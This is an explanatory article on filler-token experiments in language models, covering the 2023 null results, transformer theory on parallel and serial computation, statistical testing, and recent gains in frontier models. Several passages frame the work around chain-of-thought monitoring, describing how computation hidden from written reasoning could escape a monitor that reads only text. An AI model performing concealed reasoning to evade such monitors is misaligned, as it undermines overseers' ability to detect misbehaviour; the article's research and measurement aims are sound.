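# Filler tokens in language models: from the null results of 2023 to the gains in recent frontier models

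## What is a filler-token test, and how is a gain measured?

A filler-token test checks whether a large language model answers more questions correctly when the experimenter puts meaningless text, such as a row of dots, between the question and the place where the model must answer. Tests in 2023 found almost no benefit in the chat models of the time. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) credit Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with showing from December 2025 on that newer models gain from filler without being trained to use it.

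Suppose an experimenter wants a model to calculate ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2, where "15 mod 7" means the remainder when 15 is divided by 7. The experimenter can ask the question in three ways.

| Way of asking | Text between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 1 + 3 = 4. 15 mod 7 = 1. 4 − 1 = 3. 3 × 2 = 6. |
| Immediate answer | None |
| Filler | 1 2 3 4 5 6 … 100 |

The right answer is 6 each time. The sum comes from *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), which tested 13 models. The three-way comparison comes from *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024). Researchers call the written reasoning a chain of thought (CoT) and an answer without it a no-CoT answer. An answer after filler is still a no-CoT answer, because the model hasn't written down any of its working.

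Text counts as filler if it is the same for every question. Counting to 100, for example, gives no hint about 15 mod 7, and the same count would precede the answer to any other question. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, animal names, the NATO alphabet and repetitions of the word "pause". Repeating the question does not fit this definition because the text changes with the question, although some researchers also count it as filler.

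### How a dot can carry a computation

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Counting from 1 to 100 takes about 200 tokens. Nearly all current models are transformers, which keep a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream at each token's position. In DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, this vector has 7,168 entries. It starts out representing only the token itself, and then each layer of the network adds to it in turn. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, and Qwen3-235B, another open-weight model, has 94. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the final vector at the last position determines the next token.

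Most of the work in a layer stays within one position. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions, according to *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracing data through AI applications. At every position, the layer computes three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys at other positions, and the better the match, the more of that other position's value it adds to the current stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that each attention head (a layer has many, side by side) draws only on the current position and those before it. Later text therefore cannot change the keys and values at an earlier position, so the model computes them once and stores them in a cache called the KV cache.

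If a dot is added after the question, its vector at the bottom of the network represents only a dot, whatever the question was. A few layers up, attention has brought in parts of the question, and the layers above can work on them. By layer 20, say, the dot's vector might encode that 15 mod 7 is 1. The corresponding keys and values go into the KV cache, where the position that produces the answer can use them. The dot looks the same in the text after every question, but its vectors in the higher layers differ from question to question.

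The order therefore matters. Dots placed before the question cannot receive any information from it, so their vectors would be the same for every question and could not hold any part of the solution. Brauer and colleagues tried filler before the question and found no gain on their tasks.

### Parallel and serial work

A hundred dots give the model a hundred more vectors to work on in parallel, but no extra layers. Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers and forward through the text, never back down to an earlier layer. Suppose the vector at the first dot of a 94-layer model first holds some result after layer 60. The second dot can use that result at layer 61 at the earliest, and a third dot can build on that at layer 62. After 34 such steps, no layers are left, however many dots remain.

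Written reasoning gets around this. When the vector at the last position has passed through the top layer, the model turns it into a token, such as "4", which enters the network again at the bottom. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in their position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. Ten written tokens allow ten trips through the whole network, each building on the one before. A token carries little information, since it is one choice from a fixed vocabulary (roughly 129,000 tokens in DeepSeek V3), but that is enough for an intermediate result like "4". Dots can't pass on results this way, even if the model writes them itself, because a dot is the same whatever the model has just worked out.

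Dots could help with problems that split into steps that don't depend on one another. The greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both, can be found with or without such steps. Euclid's algorithm takes remainders. For 252 and 105, it divides 252 by 105 and gets remainder 42, divides 105 by 42 and gets 21, then divides 42 by 21 and gets 0, so the answer is 21. This takes only three divisions, but none can start before the previous one has finished. A cruder method tests every number from 1 to 105 to see whether it divides both. This takes 105 tests, but each needs only the two original numbers, so 105 positions could run them at the same time, and the model would then only have to pick the largest number that passed. A row of dots has room for these parallel tests, while Euclid's serial method suits written reasoning. The example doesn't show whether any model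 actually uses dots this way.

Pfau and colleagues worked out such a parallel scheme in more detail for the problem of deciding whether a list contains three entries that add up to zero (adding each digit separately, modulo 10). In one layer, each dot adds up one pair from the list. In the next layer, each dot searches the list for a third entry that would bring its pair's sum to zero. The answer position then checks whether any dot has found one. A longer list has more pairs and needs more dots, but no more layers. Dots can't be used this way for reasoning in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, a limit that can be stated exactly using complexity theory.

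Most questions mix parallel and sequential work. In the arithmetic problem at the beginning, a model can compute 1 + 3 and 15 mod 7 in parallel, but it needs both results before it can subtract, and it has to subtract before it can multiply. A single step of arithmetic may well take many layers, so three steps in a row may be a lot even for a network with 94 layers. Extra positions should help if the model lacks space for intermediate work, but not if it lacks layers.

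### Why researchers ask

One reason to run a filler-token test is to learn why models do better on most benchmarks when they reason in writing. The improvement could come from the content of the steps or simply from the additional tokens, each of which brings more computation. The test isolates the effect of the additional tokens by using filler in place of the reasoning steps.

The more important reason is oversight. A developer can use an automated monitor to read a model's chain of thought and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues recommend this, though they acknowledge that it will miss some misbehaviour. Part of their argument is that models sometimes have to write out their reasoning, because hard tasks need a working memory and, in a transformer, any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through the text at some point. If filler raises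 accuracy, some useful computation does not appear in the text, and a monitor that reads only the text cannot detect it.

This does not refute Korbak and colleagues' argument. Filler adds no serial steps, so a model must still write out any plan that needs more serial steps than its layers allow. The worry is about plans that fit within that limit. Korbak and colleagues concede that some dangerous tasks may not take much reasoning, and fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models learn to do more inside the network. Filler tests are one way to measure how much a model can already do without writing out its reasoning.

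Baherwani and colleagues add a commercial motive, which is that improving accuracy with filler could cost less than doing so with a chain of thought, depending on how a company runs its service. Hardware can process a prompt's text all at once, whereas a model has to write its reasoning token by token. On the problems they tested, however, filler helped much less than written reasoning did.

### Setting up the comparison

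Baherwani and colleagues used a system prompt that told most of their models to answer immediately with only the number. The prompt then shows solved questions, known as few-shot examples (ten of them make a "10-shot" prompt), followed by the question to answer. In the filler condition, the same filler appears in every example and after the final question. The same prompt without filler gives the baseline, the model's no-CoT accuracy. The gain is the accuracy with filler minus the baseline, in percentage points.

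Brauer and colleagues use five examples. In one, the question is Søren Kierkegaard's age at death plus 96, followed by a row of dots and the answer, 138. They also tell the model in the system prompt that filler is coming. The experimenter can write the filler into the prompt or the reply, or have the model write it.

The questions must leave room for a gain. Baherwani and colleagues chose four-digit multiplication because most models already solved more than 90% of three-digit problems without reasoning but could not solve five-digit ones. For sums like the Kierkegaard one, Brauer and colleagues first asked the model for each fact on its own and dropped any fact it got right less than three times in four, so that a wrong answer was less likely to mean the model didn't know the fact.

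Some models reason in writing even when the prompt forbids it. If the experimenter discards those replies, the remaining questions tend to be easier, which inflates the measured accuracy. This selection effect also makes the comparison unfair, because the two conditions no longer cover the same questions. Where the developer allows it, the experimenter can largely prevent written reasoning by starting the model's reply with "Answer:".

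### Testing whether a gain is real

A difference between two scores is more informative when both come from the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two candidates, one who scored 50% on this year's exam and another who scored 60% on last year's. Last year's exam may have been easier, so the ten-point gap would be stronger evidence if both had taken the same exam. Filler tests can use the same questions in every condition. Baherwani and colleagues, for example, gave a model the same 1,000 problems per task in each condition.

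To use it, the analysis has to look at individual questions. The usual tool is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions twice, once without filler and once with it. Filler turns 90 answers from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong.

| Invented data | Right with filler | Wrong with filler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
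| Right without filler | 410 | 40 | 450 |
| Wrong without filler | 90 | 460 | 550 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The baseline is 45%, the accuracy with filler is 50%, and the gain is 5 points. McNemar's test leaves out the 870 questions on which nothing changed. Of the other 130, 90 went from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. If filler made no difference, they should have split about evenly. The statistic measures the departure from an even split as the difference squared divided by the sum, which is (90 − 40)² / 130 = 19.2. A value at least that large would occur by chance about once in 100,000 times (p ≈ 0.00001).

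Someone who saw only the two percentages would have to treat them as results from separate sets of 1,000 questions. The same 5 points then give p ≈ 0.025, which is weak evidence if the experimenter has tried several kinds of filler. The reason for the gap is in a formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of model tests by a researcher at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The variance of the difference between two average scores on the same n questions is

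(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n,

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when both conditions succeed and fail on the same questions. In the invented data the two variances are 0.2475 and 0.25 and the covariance is 0.185. The standard error of the gain comes to 1.1 points. Drop the covariance, as the comparison of separate samples does, and it doubles to 2.2.

If the two runs had been unrelated, we would expect about 275 answers to change from wrong to right and 225 from right to wrong. The gain would still be 5 points, but McNemar's statistic would fall to 50² / 500 = 5, and p would again be 0.025. So the size of the gain alone doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

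Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to add the atomic numbers of two elements, using 1,500 different pairs. With counting as filler, 135 answers changed from wrong to right, and McNemar's test gave p ≈ 0.0005. That p-value implies that about 80 to 85 answers changed from right to wrong, so the net gain was only about 3 percentage points, though it is unlikely to be due to chance.

An answer can change even when the filler has no effect, because models usually pick their tokens with some randomness. Wang calls this prediction noise and finds that in comparisons between models it typically exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. McNemar's test allows for it, since random changes should turn right answers wrong as often as wrong answers right, but the noise still makes a small gain harder to detect. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces it. When the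 answer is a single token, Miller recommends using the probability that the model gives to the right token, which removes this noise.

Testing many fillers also raises the risk of a false positive. If none of 17 kinds had a real effect, about one comparison would still be expected to reach p < 0.05 by chance. Baherwani and colleagues therefore give more weight to effects that recur across settings than to any single result.

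Even when a gain recurs, its cause remains uncertain. Filler moves the answer to a later position in the text, changes which tokens the model can attend to, and may also act as a cue for how to respond. For these reasons, Baherwani and colleagues do not attribute their gains to extra computation alone.

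## What did the tests of 2023 find, and what did they leave open?

The tests of 2023 grew out of an experiment from the year before. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that large models solve many more word problems if the few-shot examples contain written reasoning. To see whether the content of the reasoning mattered, they also tried replacing it with dots, one for each character of the equation that solves the problem. With dots, Google's 137-billion-parameter model LaMDA solved 6.4% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 14.3% with written reasoning and 6.5% with neither. On three other collections of word problems, the dots lowered its accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points. But the rows of dots were short, because an equation such as 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 has only about a dozen characters.

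### Dots in place of reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried longer rows of dots on a wider range of questions. They wanted to know whether a chain of thought shows how a model really arrives at its answer. It might not if the model used the extra tokens for computation unrelated to the words, in which case dots should raise accuracy too.

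Lanham and colleagues tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Their prompt had no few-shot examples. In it, the words "Let's think step by step" follow the question, and the model's reasoning comes next. A second message then asks for the single most likely answer. For the filler test, they replaced the reasoning with tokens that each consisted of a space and three periods. They wrote these tokens into the model's reply themselves, which makes this prefilled filler. They had already collected 100 chains of thought for each question, and they tried filler lengths from zero up to the length of the longest of these chains, in steps of five tokens.

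Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight test sets. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA it fell slightly as the rows of filler tokens got longer, perhaps because models rarely see such rows in training. Lanham and colleagues concluded that models don't do helpful unstated reasoning when given only extra computation.

How much this result can tell us depends on how much room there was for a gain. The same paper gives the model's accuracy with and without written reasoning:

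| Task | Type of question | Without CoT | With CoT | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | +15.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Facts that people often get wrong | 59% | 63% | +4.4 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | +3.8 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 82% | 84% | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 88% | 90% | +2.3 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from a civil service exam | 42% | 43% | +1.0 |
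| ARC Easy | Easier school science | 96% | 96% | +0.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 71% | 66% | −4.7 |

Written reasoning added an average of only 1.5 points on the tasks other than AQuA. On ARC Easy the model had almost nothing left to gain. On LogiQA it got more than half the questions wrong, but written reasoning barely helped, so a shortage of tokens was probably not what held it back. Another experiment in the paper also suggests that written reasoning mattered more on AQuA. When Lanham and colleagues cut the chain of thought short, the final answer changed more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets.

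Although filler could in principle help where written reasoning doesn't, AQuA is the only one of the eight that properly tests whether dots can replace reasoning. Dots didn't help there either. But algebra problems usually take several steps in a row, and the model scored 28% without reasoning, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A model could fail to use dots on problems like these and still be able to use them on others.

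Another small problem is that the baseline seems to have included filler too. Judging by the prompt that Lanham and colleagues print, about thirty tokens of fixed wording stood between the question and the answer even when there were no dots, including "Let's think step by step" and the request for the most likely answer. Those words are the same for every question, so they are effectively filler. If a model can get most of the benefit of filler from the first few dozen extra positions, this comparison would not have shown it.

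### The GPT-4 exception

Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research tested more models, on problems closer to pure calculation. Greenblatt, who later reported the gains in newer models, ran some of the initial experiments. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, used four mathematics tasks:

- GSM8K word problems
- the next term of a quadratic sequence
- the greatest common divisor of two numbers
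- the sum of 10 to 15 numbers between −30 and 30

GPT-4 answered all four, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 answered only some. Sachan also ran the older GPT-3 models on thirteen tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, whose problems mostly need several steps of reasoning. For GPT-3, OpenAI's service provided the probability of the right answer, which Sachan expected to be less noisy than accuracy.

Each prompt included three solved examples, and the models had to write the filler themselves (generated filler). Sachan explained in a comment that generated filler looks more like a chain of thought than filler in the prompt does. In one prompt, the models were told to count to 10 before answering, and each example had a question such as GCD(128, 352), the numbers from 1 to 10, and the answer, 32. The other filler in the main tests was the alphabet. Sachan dropped rows of dots and stock phrases like "Certainly,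 I can assist you with that" after they did poorly in early trials.

Filler tokens did not help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 often made mistakes in the filler itself, such as skipping a number when counting to 20. GPT-4 gained about 10 points on GSM8K. The gain was highly significant by McNemar's test, and a slightly different prompt gave a similar result. GPT-4 did not improve on quadratic sequences, and its results on the greatest common divisor were noisy, with no clear trend. Sachan describes the addition results as noisy with no clear trend at one point and as a weak improvement at another.

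This is nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts. Sachan singled out the greatest common divisor as a task suited to parallel work, since each position can test a different divisor. But the one large gain came on word problems, which Sachan counted among the tasks that depend on serial steps.

Sachan called the results unpolished and said that using BIG-Bench Hard was probably a mistake, because its tasks need serial steps and leave little to compute in parallel. Sachan recommended testing tasks on which parallel computation should help, training models on filler, and trying more natural filler phrases that models often see between a question and its answer.

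In the comments below the post, readers tried to explain why only GPT-4 had gained, and only on GSM8K. One suggested that chat training, in which OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on human ratings of its answers, may have made it worse at mathematics. A string of letters or numbers is so unlike a normal chat that it might push the model back towards what it had learned before. In support, another reader cited OpenAI's figures, according to which GPT-4 lost nine points on a calculus exam through this training, although its average over all exams hardly changed. Sachan doubted the explanation because GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 had gone through similar training and didn't gain. It was also unclear why filler should resemble the earlier training data any more than it resembles the chat data.

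The same commenter suggested that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only some of its parts. If so, strange input might send a question to better experts than usual. Sachan replied that it would be surprising if training had left the routing poor enough to lower scores on ordinary mathematics problems by 10 points.

A third idea was that GPT-4 might have been the first model large enough to learn to use filler, much as written reasoning helps only large models. The objection was that Claude 2 was not far behind GPT-4, so the ability would have had to appear within that small gap. The idea's defender replied that any explanation has to account for why only one model improved.

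One reader in the discussion ran a quick test that bears on the chat-training idea. The reader asked GPT-3.5 for poems that don't rhyme, because OpenAI's chat models tended to rhyme even when asked not to. Four of five poems did not rhyme when about 30 lines of the letter "a" came before the request, compared with one of six without those lines. This fits the idea that strange text weakens the habits of chat training, but the test did not involve GPT-4 or mathematics. Nobody in the discussion reported a test of the other two explanations.

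Another, more mundane possibility is that GPT-4, which wrote its own filler, included some working despite the instruction to give the answer directly. Sachan doesn't report checking for this. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on GSM8K problems, as one reader pointed out, which makes GSM8K an odd benchmark for this model. One gain on one task, in a model whose design OpenAI had not published, could not settle whether filler gives models useful computation.

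One commenter argued that extra computation could not be the reason, because then nearly every model should gain on many benchmarks. This assumes that any transformer can use additional positions as soon as it has them, but a model may have to learn to use them.

### A problem that a small transformer can solve only with dots

Large chat models may have failed to gain from dots because no transformer can use them, because these models had not learned to, or because the questions were unsuitable. So Pfau and colleagues looked for a problem on which dots should help, and trained a small model on it.

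The problem, called 3SUM, is the one from the parallel scheme described earlier. The model has to say whether any three entries in a list add up to zero, digit by digit and without carrying, so 7 + 3 gives 0. Take the entries A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. Four entries make six pairs, and each pair gets its own dot:

| Dot | Pair | Sum of the pair | Entry that would bring it to zero | In the list? |
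|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B | 70 | 30 | No |
| 2 | A + C | 27 | 83 | No |
| 3 | A + D | 18 | 92 | No |
| 4 | B + C | 97 | 13 | Yes, D |
| 5 | B + D | 88 | 22 | Yes, C |
| 6 | C + D | 35 | 75 | Yes, B |

Because B, C and D add up to zero, the dots for the pairs B and C, B and D, and C and D all have a matching third entry, though one match would have been enough for the answer.

Without dots, the problem gets hard as the list grows. Twelve entries make 220 possible trios, and attention compares only two positions at a time. If a dot holds the sum of a pair, attention can easily check a trio by comparing that dot with a third entry. Twelve entries make 66 pairs, so 66 dots would be enough.

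Pfau and colleagues trained a small model with the Llama architecture, with 34 million parameters and four layers, from scratch on 10 million examples. With lists of six three-digit entries, it learned to solve the problem with or without dots. With twelve entries, it reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without, which they describe as near random. The model without dots went through the training data 25 times and the one with dots only five times, so more training did not explain the difference.

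They also tested whether the dots carried part of the solution. They took a model trained on lists of 14 entries and retrained only its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. This makes sense because there were about twice as many dots as pairs of entries. On an easier version of the problem, which a model can solve without filler, 2% of the dots were enough for perfect accuracy.

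In a second task, the model has to count the pairs in a list that add up to zero. The list is in code and the key comes last, so the model can't start counting while it reads the list, much as when a question comes at the end of a long document. Accuracy was 79% without intermediate tokens, 94% with filler and 95% with written reasoning. The filler was the coded list repeated with dots in between, so it was closer to repeating the question than to plain dots.

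These experiments show that a transformer can use dots for computation, but the conditions were very favourable. Pfau and colleagues chose problems that suit parallel computation, fed the 3SUM entries to the model as ready-made vectors instead of ordinary text, and added information about positions to make the task easier.

### Learning to use the dots

The 3SUM model's success depended heavily on its training data. Half of the examples contained dots, and the other half contained a written solution that listed the sum of every pair in a fixed order. Each step of that solution depends only on the original list, so the model could learn from it what to compute at each dot.

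When Pfau and colleagues trained the model on dots alone, it stayed at about 71% on lists of 14 entries in all three runs, no better than without filler. They also tried more natural written solutions, which go through the trios, add up the first digits and move on to the next digits only if the first ones come to zero. Each step depends on the result of the one before, which a row of dots cannot imitate directly. In eight of nine runs the model learned nothing useful about dots. In the ninth it did well, but almost as well with a tenth of the dots.

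People mostly reason in sequence, using each result to decide what to work out next, so ordinary text contains few examples that could teach a model to use filler tokens. This may explain the null results in chat models.

Models can also learn to use extra tokens without training on solutions like those for 3SUM. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) inserted a special "pause" token at random places in ordinary text during pretraining and used it again in fine-tuning. Their model with 1 billion parameters beat a conventionally trained one on eight of nine tasks, with an 18-point lead on a reading comprehension test. Adding pauses only in fine-tuning gave mixed results, and rows of periods did not help the conventionally trained model.

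Neither study showed whether a much larger model would learn the skill from ordinary training. Pfau and colleagues warned against assuming that larger models would fail because existing ones had. They expected the skill to emerge if problems in natural language often have parallel solutions and ordinary text teaches models to find them, but they expected adding whole numbers to be too easy for large models to need filler. DeepSeek V3's gain of about 3 points on sums of atomic numbers is weak evidence against this last expectation, although those questions also require the model to recall two facts.

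### What no number of dots can do

Even a model that has learned to use dots perfectly can't solve every problem with them. The limit comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. It involves TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of simple gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Each gate checks whether all of its inputs are on, whether any are, or whether most are. The number of gates can grow with the input length n, but no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

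A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, because a threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates polynomial in the input length n can simulate it. Adding n² dots makes the circuit larger, but the number of gates is still polynomial in n and the number of layers doesn't change, so the model still can't solve problems outside TC⁰.

If standard conjectures hold, many familiar problems lie outside this class, such as deciding whether any route connects two points in a network, or tracking objects through a long series of swaps, as in a shell game. A transformer can solve these problems if it writes a long enough chain of thought.

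Dots can make a large difference within TC⁰. Pfau and colleagues left open whether a transformer with enough dots can solve every problem in the class. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that a slightly idealised transformer can. They write each problem as a logical formula, such as "there are entries i, j and k that add up to zero". They then assign a dot to every combination of i, j and k, and each layer evaluates one more part of the formula for all combinations at once. A formula with three variables needs n³ dots in this construction. The pair method for 3SUM needs fewer, because it uses attention to find the third entry.

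*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) found that this result hardly depends on the type of attention or the length of the vectors. Numerical precision matters more. If the model keeps a fixed number of digits for each value as the input grows, dots let it solve only problems in a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates and cannot decide whether most of the bits in a long string are ones.

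These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, and they show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Little follows from them about how a 94-layer model will handle a short question. Without written reasoning, such a model may well be unable to track a thousand swaps in a shell game, but it may still be able to track five.

### Does filler add serial depth?

Filler dots do not change the number of layers in a model. In online discussions of Pfau and colleagues' paper, some readers took this as evidence that models cannot do long reasoning in secret. Others replied that filler could still help with problems that look serial.

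Their main argument is that extra positions can reduce the number of layers each step takes. For example, if a 94-layer model needs 20 layers for each step of arithmetic, it has room for four steps. If it can spread part of the work over a row of dots and finish each step in 15 layers, it has room for six. Extra positions can't help in this way if each step already takes as few layers as possible.

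A model can also start on later steps before an earlier result is known, by computing them for every value that result could have. In ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2, the remainder must be a whole number from 0 to 6. The model could use seven dots to compute the rest of the expression, one for each possible remainder, while another position computes the actual remainder. It would then use the answer from the dot with the correct remainder. With several unknown results in a row, this quickly takes a lot of computation, because three remainders of this kind have 343 combinations.

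Some informal evidence points the other way. One participant tried questions such as "When was Obama's wife born?" and found that dots did not help, while naming the wife first helped a lot. This is probably because the model has to identify Michelle Obama in its earlier layers before it can look up her date of birth in later ones. If the layers that retrieve the date come before the model has identified her, extra positions won't help.

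Part of the disagreement is about what "serial" means. One participant argued that depth, on a reasonable definition, grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. To see how this could work, suppose a question gives a rule that turns each digit from 0 to 9 into another digit, and asks what 3 becomes after 16 applications. The obvious method is to apply the rule 16 times in a row. If ten dots follow the question, one for each digit, each dot can first look up what its digit becomes after one application. It can then read the result held by the dot for that new digit, which is its own digit's result after two applications. Repeating this step gives the result after four applications, then eight, then 16, so the process takes only four rounds after the initial lookup.

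The dots help here because a position can read only what comes before it, so the entries of the rule in the question could not all look one another up. Even 1,024 applications would take only ten rounds, which would fit in 94 layers if each round took at most nine. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the chain, so a long enough chain would need more layers than any fixed number, as the theory requires. But the number of steps in a written solution is a poor guide to the number of layers a model needs, and it would be unsafe for a monitor to rely on a plan with many steps appearing in the text.

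## How large are the gains in recent models?

This account of Greenblatt's December 2025 report relies on summaries in two later papers. According to Brauer and colleagues, filler tokens helped Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Baherwani and colleagues add that repeating the question also helped. They take the result as a sign of an emergent ability, one that appears in larger models without any training aimed at it.

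Brauer and colleagues report that accuracy rose smoothly as the filler got longer. If filler only worked as a cue, for example by signalling that a question is hard, ten tokens should help about as much as 300. The gradual rise fits better with the idea that each extra position lets the model do a little more computation, though it doesn't prove this.

Before Greenblatt, *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (September 2025) reported that filler improved question answering and mathematics in models of various sizes that had no special training. The smaller models benefited more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ability appears only at large scale.

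### Three facts in a row

In a 2026 follow-up post, Greenblatt tested questions that chain several facts together. An invented example is "What is the last letter of the capital of the US state where Elvis Presley was born?" The model has to work out Mississippi, then Jackson, then the letter n. On three-step questions, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

This gain is surprising because each step needs the result of the one before, and dots had not helped with the similar question about the birth date of Obama's wife. But Gemini 3 Pro got some three-step questions right even without filler, so its layers could probably complete all three steps at least some of the time. With filler it succeeded almost twice as often, though it still got two thirds of the questions wrong.

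### Claude Opus 4.5 on arithmetic and multiplication

Baherwani and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 1,000 problems in each of two tasks. The prompt contained ten solved examples, and the filler was a count from 1 to 100. The arithmetic task follows Greenblatt's design. Each problem nests five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99, and the operations are addition, subtraction, multiplication, whole-number division and remainders. The other task is the multiplication of two four-digit numbers. The problems in this table are invented, but they follow the same rules:

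| Task | Example | Answer | Baseline | With filler | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (((38 − 71) × 4) + (95 mod 12)) − (−56) | −65 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 11.2 |
| Multiplication | 4127 × 8356 | 34,485,212 | 71.8% | 81.8% | 10.0 |

Chance can't explain gains of this size. The paper labels its margins of 1.2 to 1.6 points for these four accuracies as 95% confidence intervals, but they match one standard error for 1,000 questions, so the real intervals are about twice as wide. Even so, treating the two conditions as separate samples gives a 95% interval of about 7 to 16 points for the arithmetic gain and 6 to 14 for the multiplication gain. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because both conditions used the same questions.

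The gain on arithmetic would have looked almost twice as large if Baherwani and colleagues had only discarded replies that contained written reasoning, instead of preventing them. When they told Opus 4.5 to write the count itself, 61% of its replies also contained reasoning. After they discarded those replies, the model got 67.4% of the remaining questions right, nearly 22 points above the baseline. Much of that gain was a selection effect. When they wrote "Answer:" into the reply, fewer than 1% of replies contained reasoning, and accuracy was 57% to 58%.

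Counting to 100 was also the best of the 17 fillers for Opus 4.5, so the gains of 11.2 and 10.0 points are near the top of what filler achieved for the model with this prompt. Repeating the word "pause" instead gave gains of 6.7 points on arithmetic and 8.9 on multiplication. The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 13 points, but that number doesn't appear in its main comparison of models.

### Facts, letters and equations

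Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 and another open-weight model, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their developers had not trained either model to reason at length before answering. The tests covered four kinds of question, with between 637 and 1,500 questions of each kind:

| Task | Example | Answer | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 128 | 54% → 72% | – |
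| 2-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon | 80 | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| 2-hop letter position | The last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana | h (Chandigarh) | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | bec = 50; cad = 2bec − 21; what is 2cad − 29? | 129 | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

In the actual equation problems, the list contains five variables with nonsense names, and some of the variables are irrelevant to the question. The model has to find the right definitions before it can calculate. The prompt contains every number, so the model doesn't have to recall anything from memory.

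Both models got about twice as many equation problems right with filler, but the two columns are not comparable on this task. Kimi K2 did so badly on the original problems that Brauer and colleagues gave it an easier version, in which every multiplier was 2 and the numbers to add or subtract were smaller. Even on the easier version, its baseline was lower than DeepSeek V3's on the original.

DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points from filler on the equation problems but only 3 on adding two atomic numbers, although the theory might suggest the opposite order. Adding atomic numbers looks well suited to filler because the model can look up both facts in parallel and then needs only one addition. An equation problem takes four operations in a row, from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. The accuracy figures alone can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that searching the list for the right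 definitions is parallel work, which would leave more layers for the arithmetic. Another is that the single addition is hard for DeepSeek V3 for some reason that extra positions don't fix.

The 3-point gain is also the least certain of the seven. It comes from a test with 50 dots, while Kimi K2's figure for the same task comes from one with 50 numbers. This suggests that Brauer and colleagues quote the best of several conditions for each model, which tends to overstate gains slightly. That matters much more for a 3-point gain than for a 30-point one. On the equations, every length of filler gave a statistically significant gain.

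Kimi K2.5, a later model that Moonshot did train to reason in writing, was tested with that reasoning switched off. With filler tokens, it improved from 39% to 48% on 2-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on the equations. Alibaba's Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter questions, from 43% to 47%, but not on addition.

### Longer filler helps, up to a point

On questions like the one about Mozart, DeepSeek V3 reached about 72% accuracy with both 100 and 500 dots. Filler made of numbers or letters gave similar results. Brauer and colleagues report that, across their tests, accuracy generally rises as the filler gets longer, then levels off, and declines when the filler is very long.

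Length here means the number of dots, numbers or letters, not tokens, so a count to 100 gives the model about twice as many positions as 100 dots. Both fillers do equally well at this length, which makes sense if the model has already gained all it can from the extra positions.

Opus 4.5 seems to benefit from longer filler than this. *preliminary explorations on latent side task uplift*, a set of experiments posted on the forum LessWrong, tested it on arithmetic problems with one to ten operations, with 100 problems for each number of operations. The model had to write "the quick brown fox" on a series of numbered lines and then answer without reasoning. Its accuracy fell to 50% at about five operations with one line of filler, and at about six with 240 lines.

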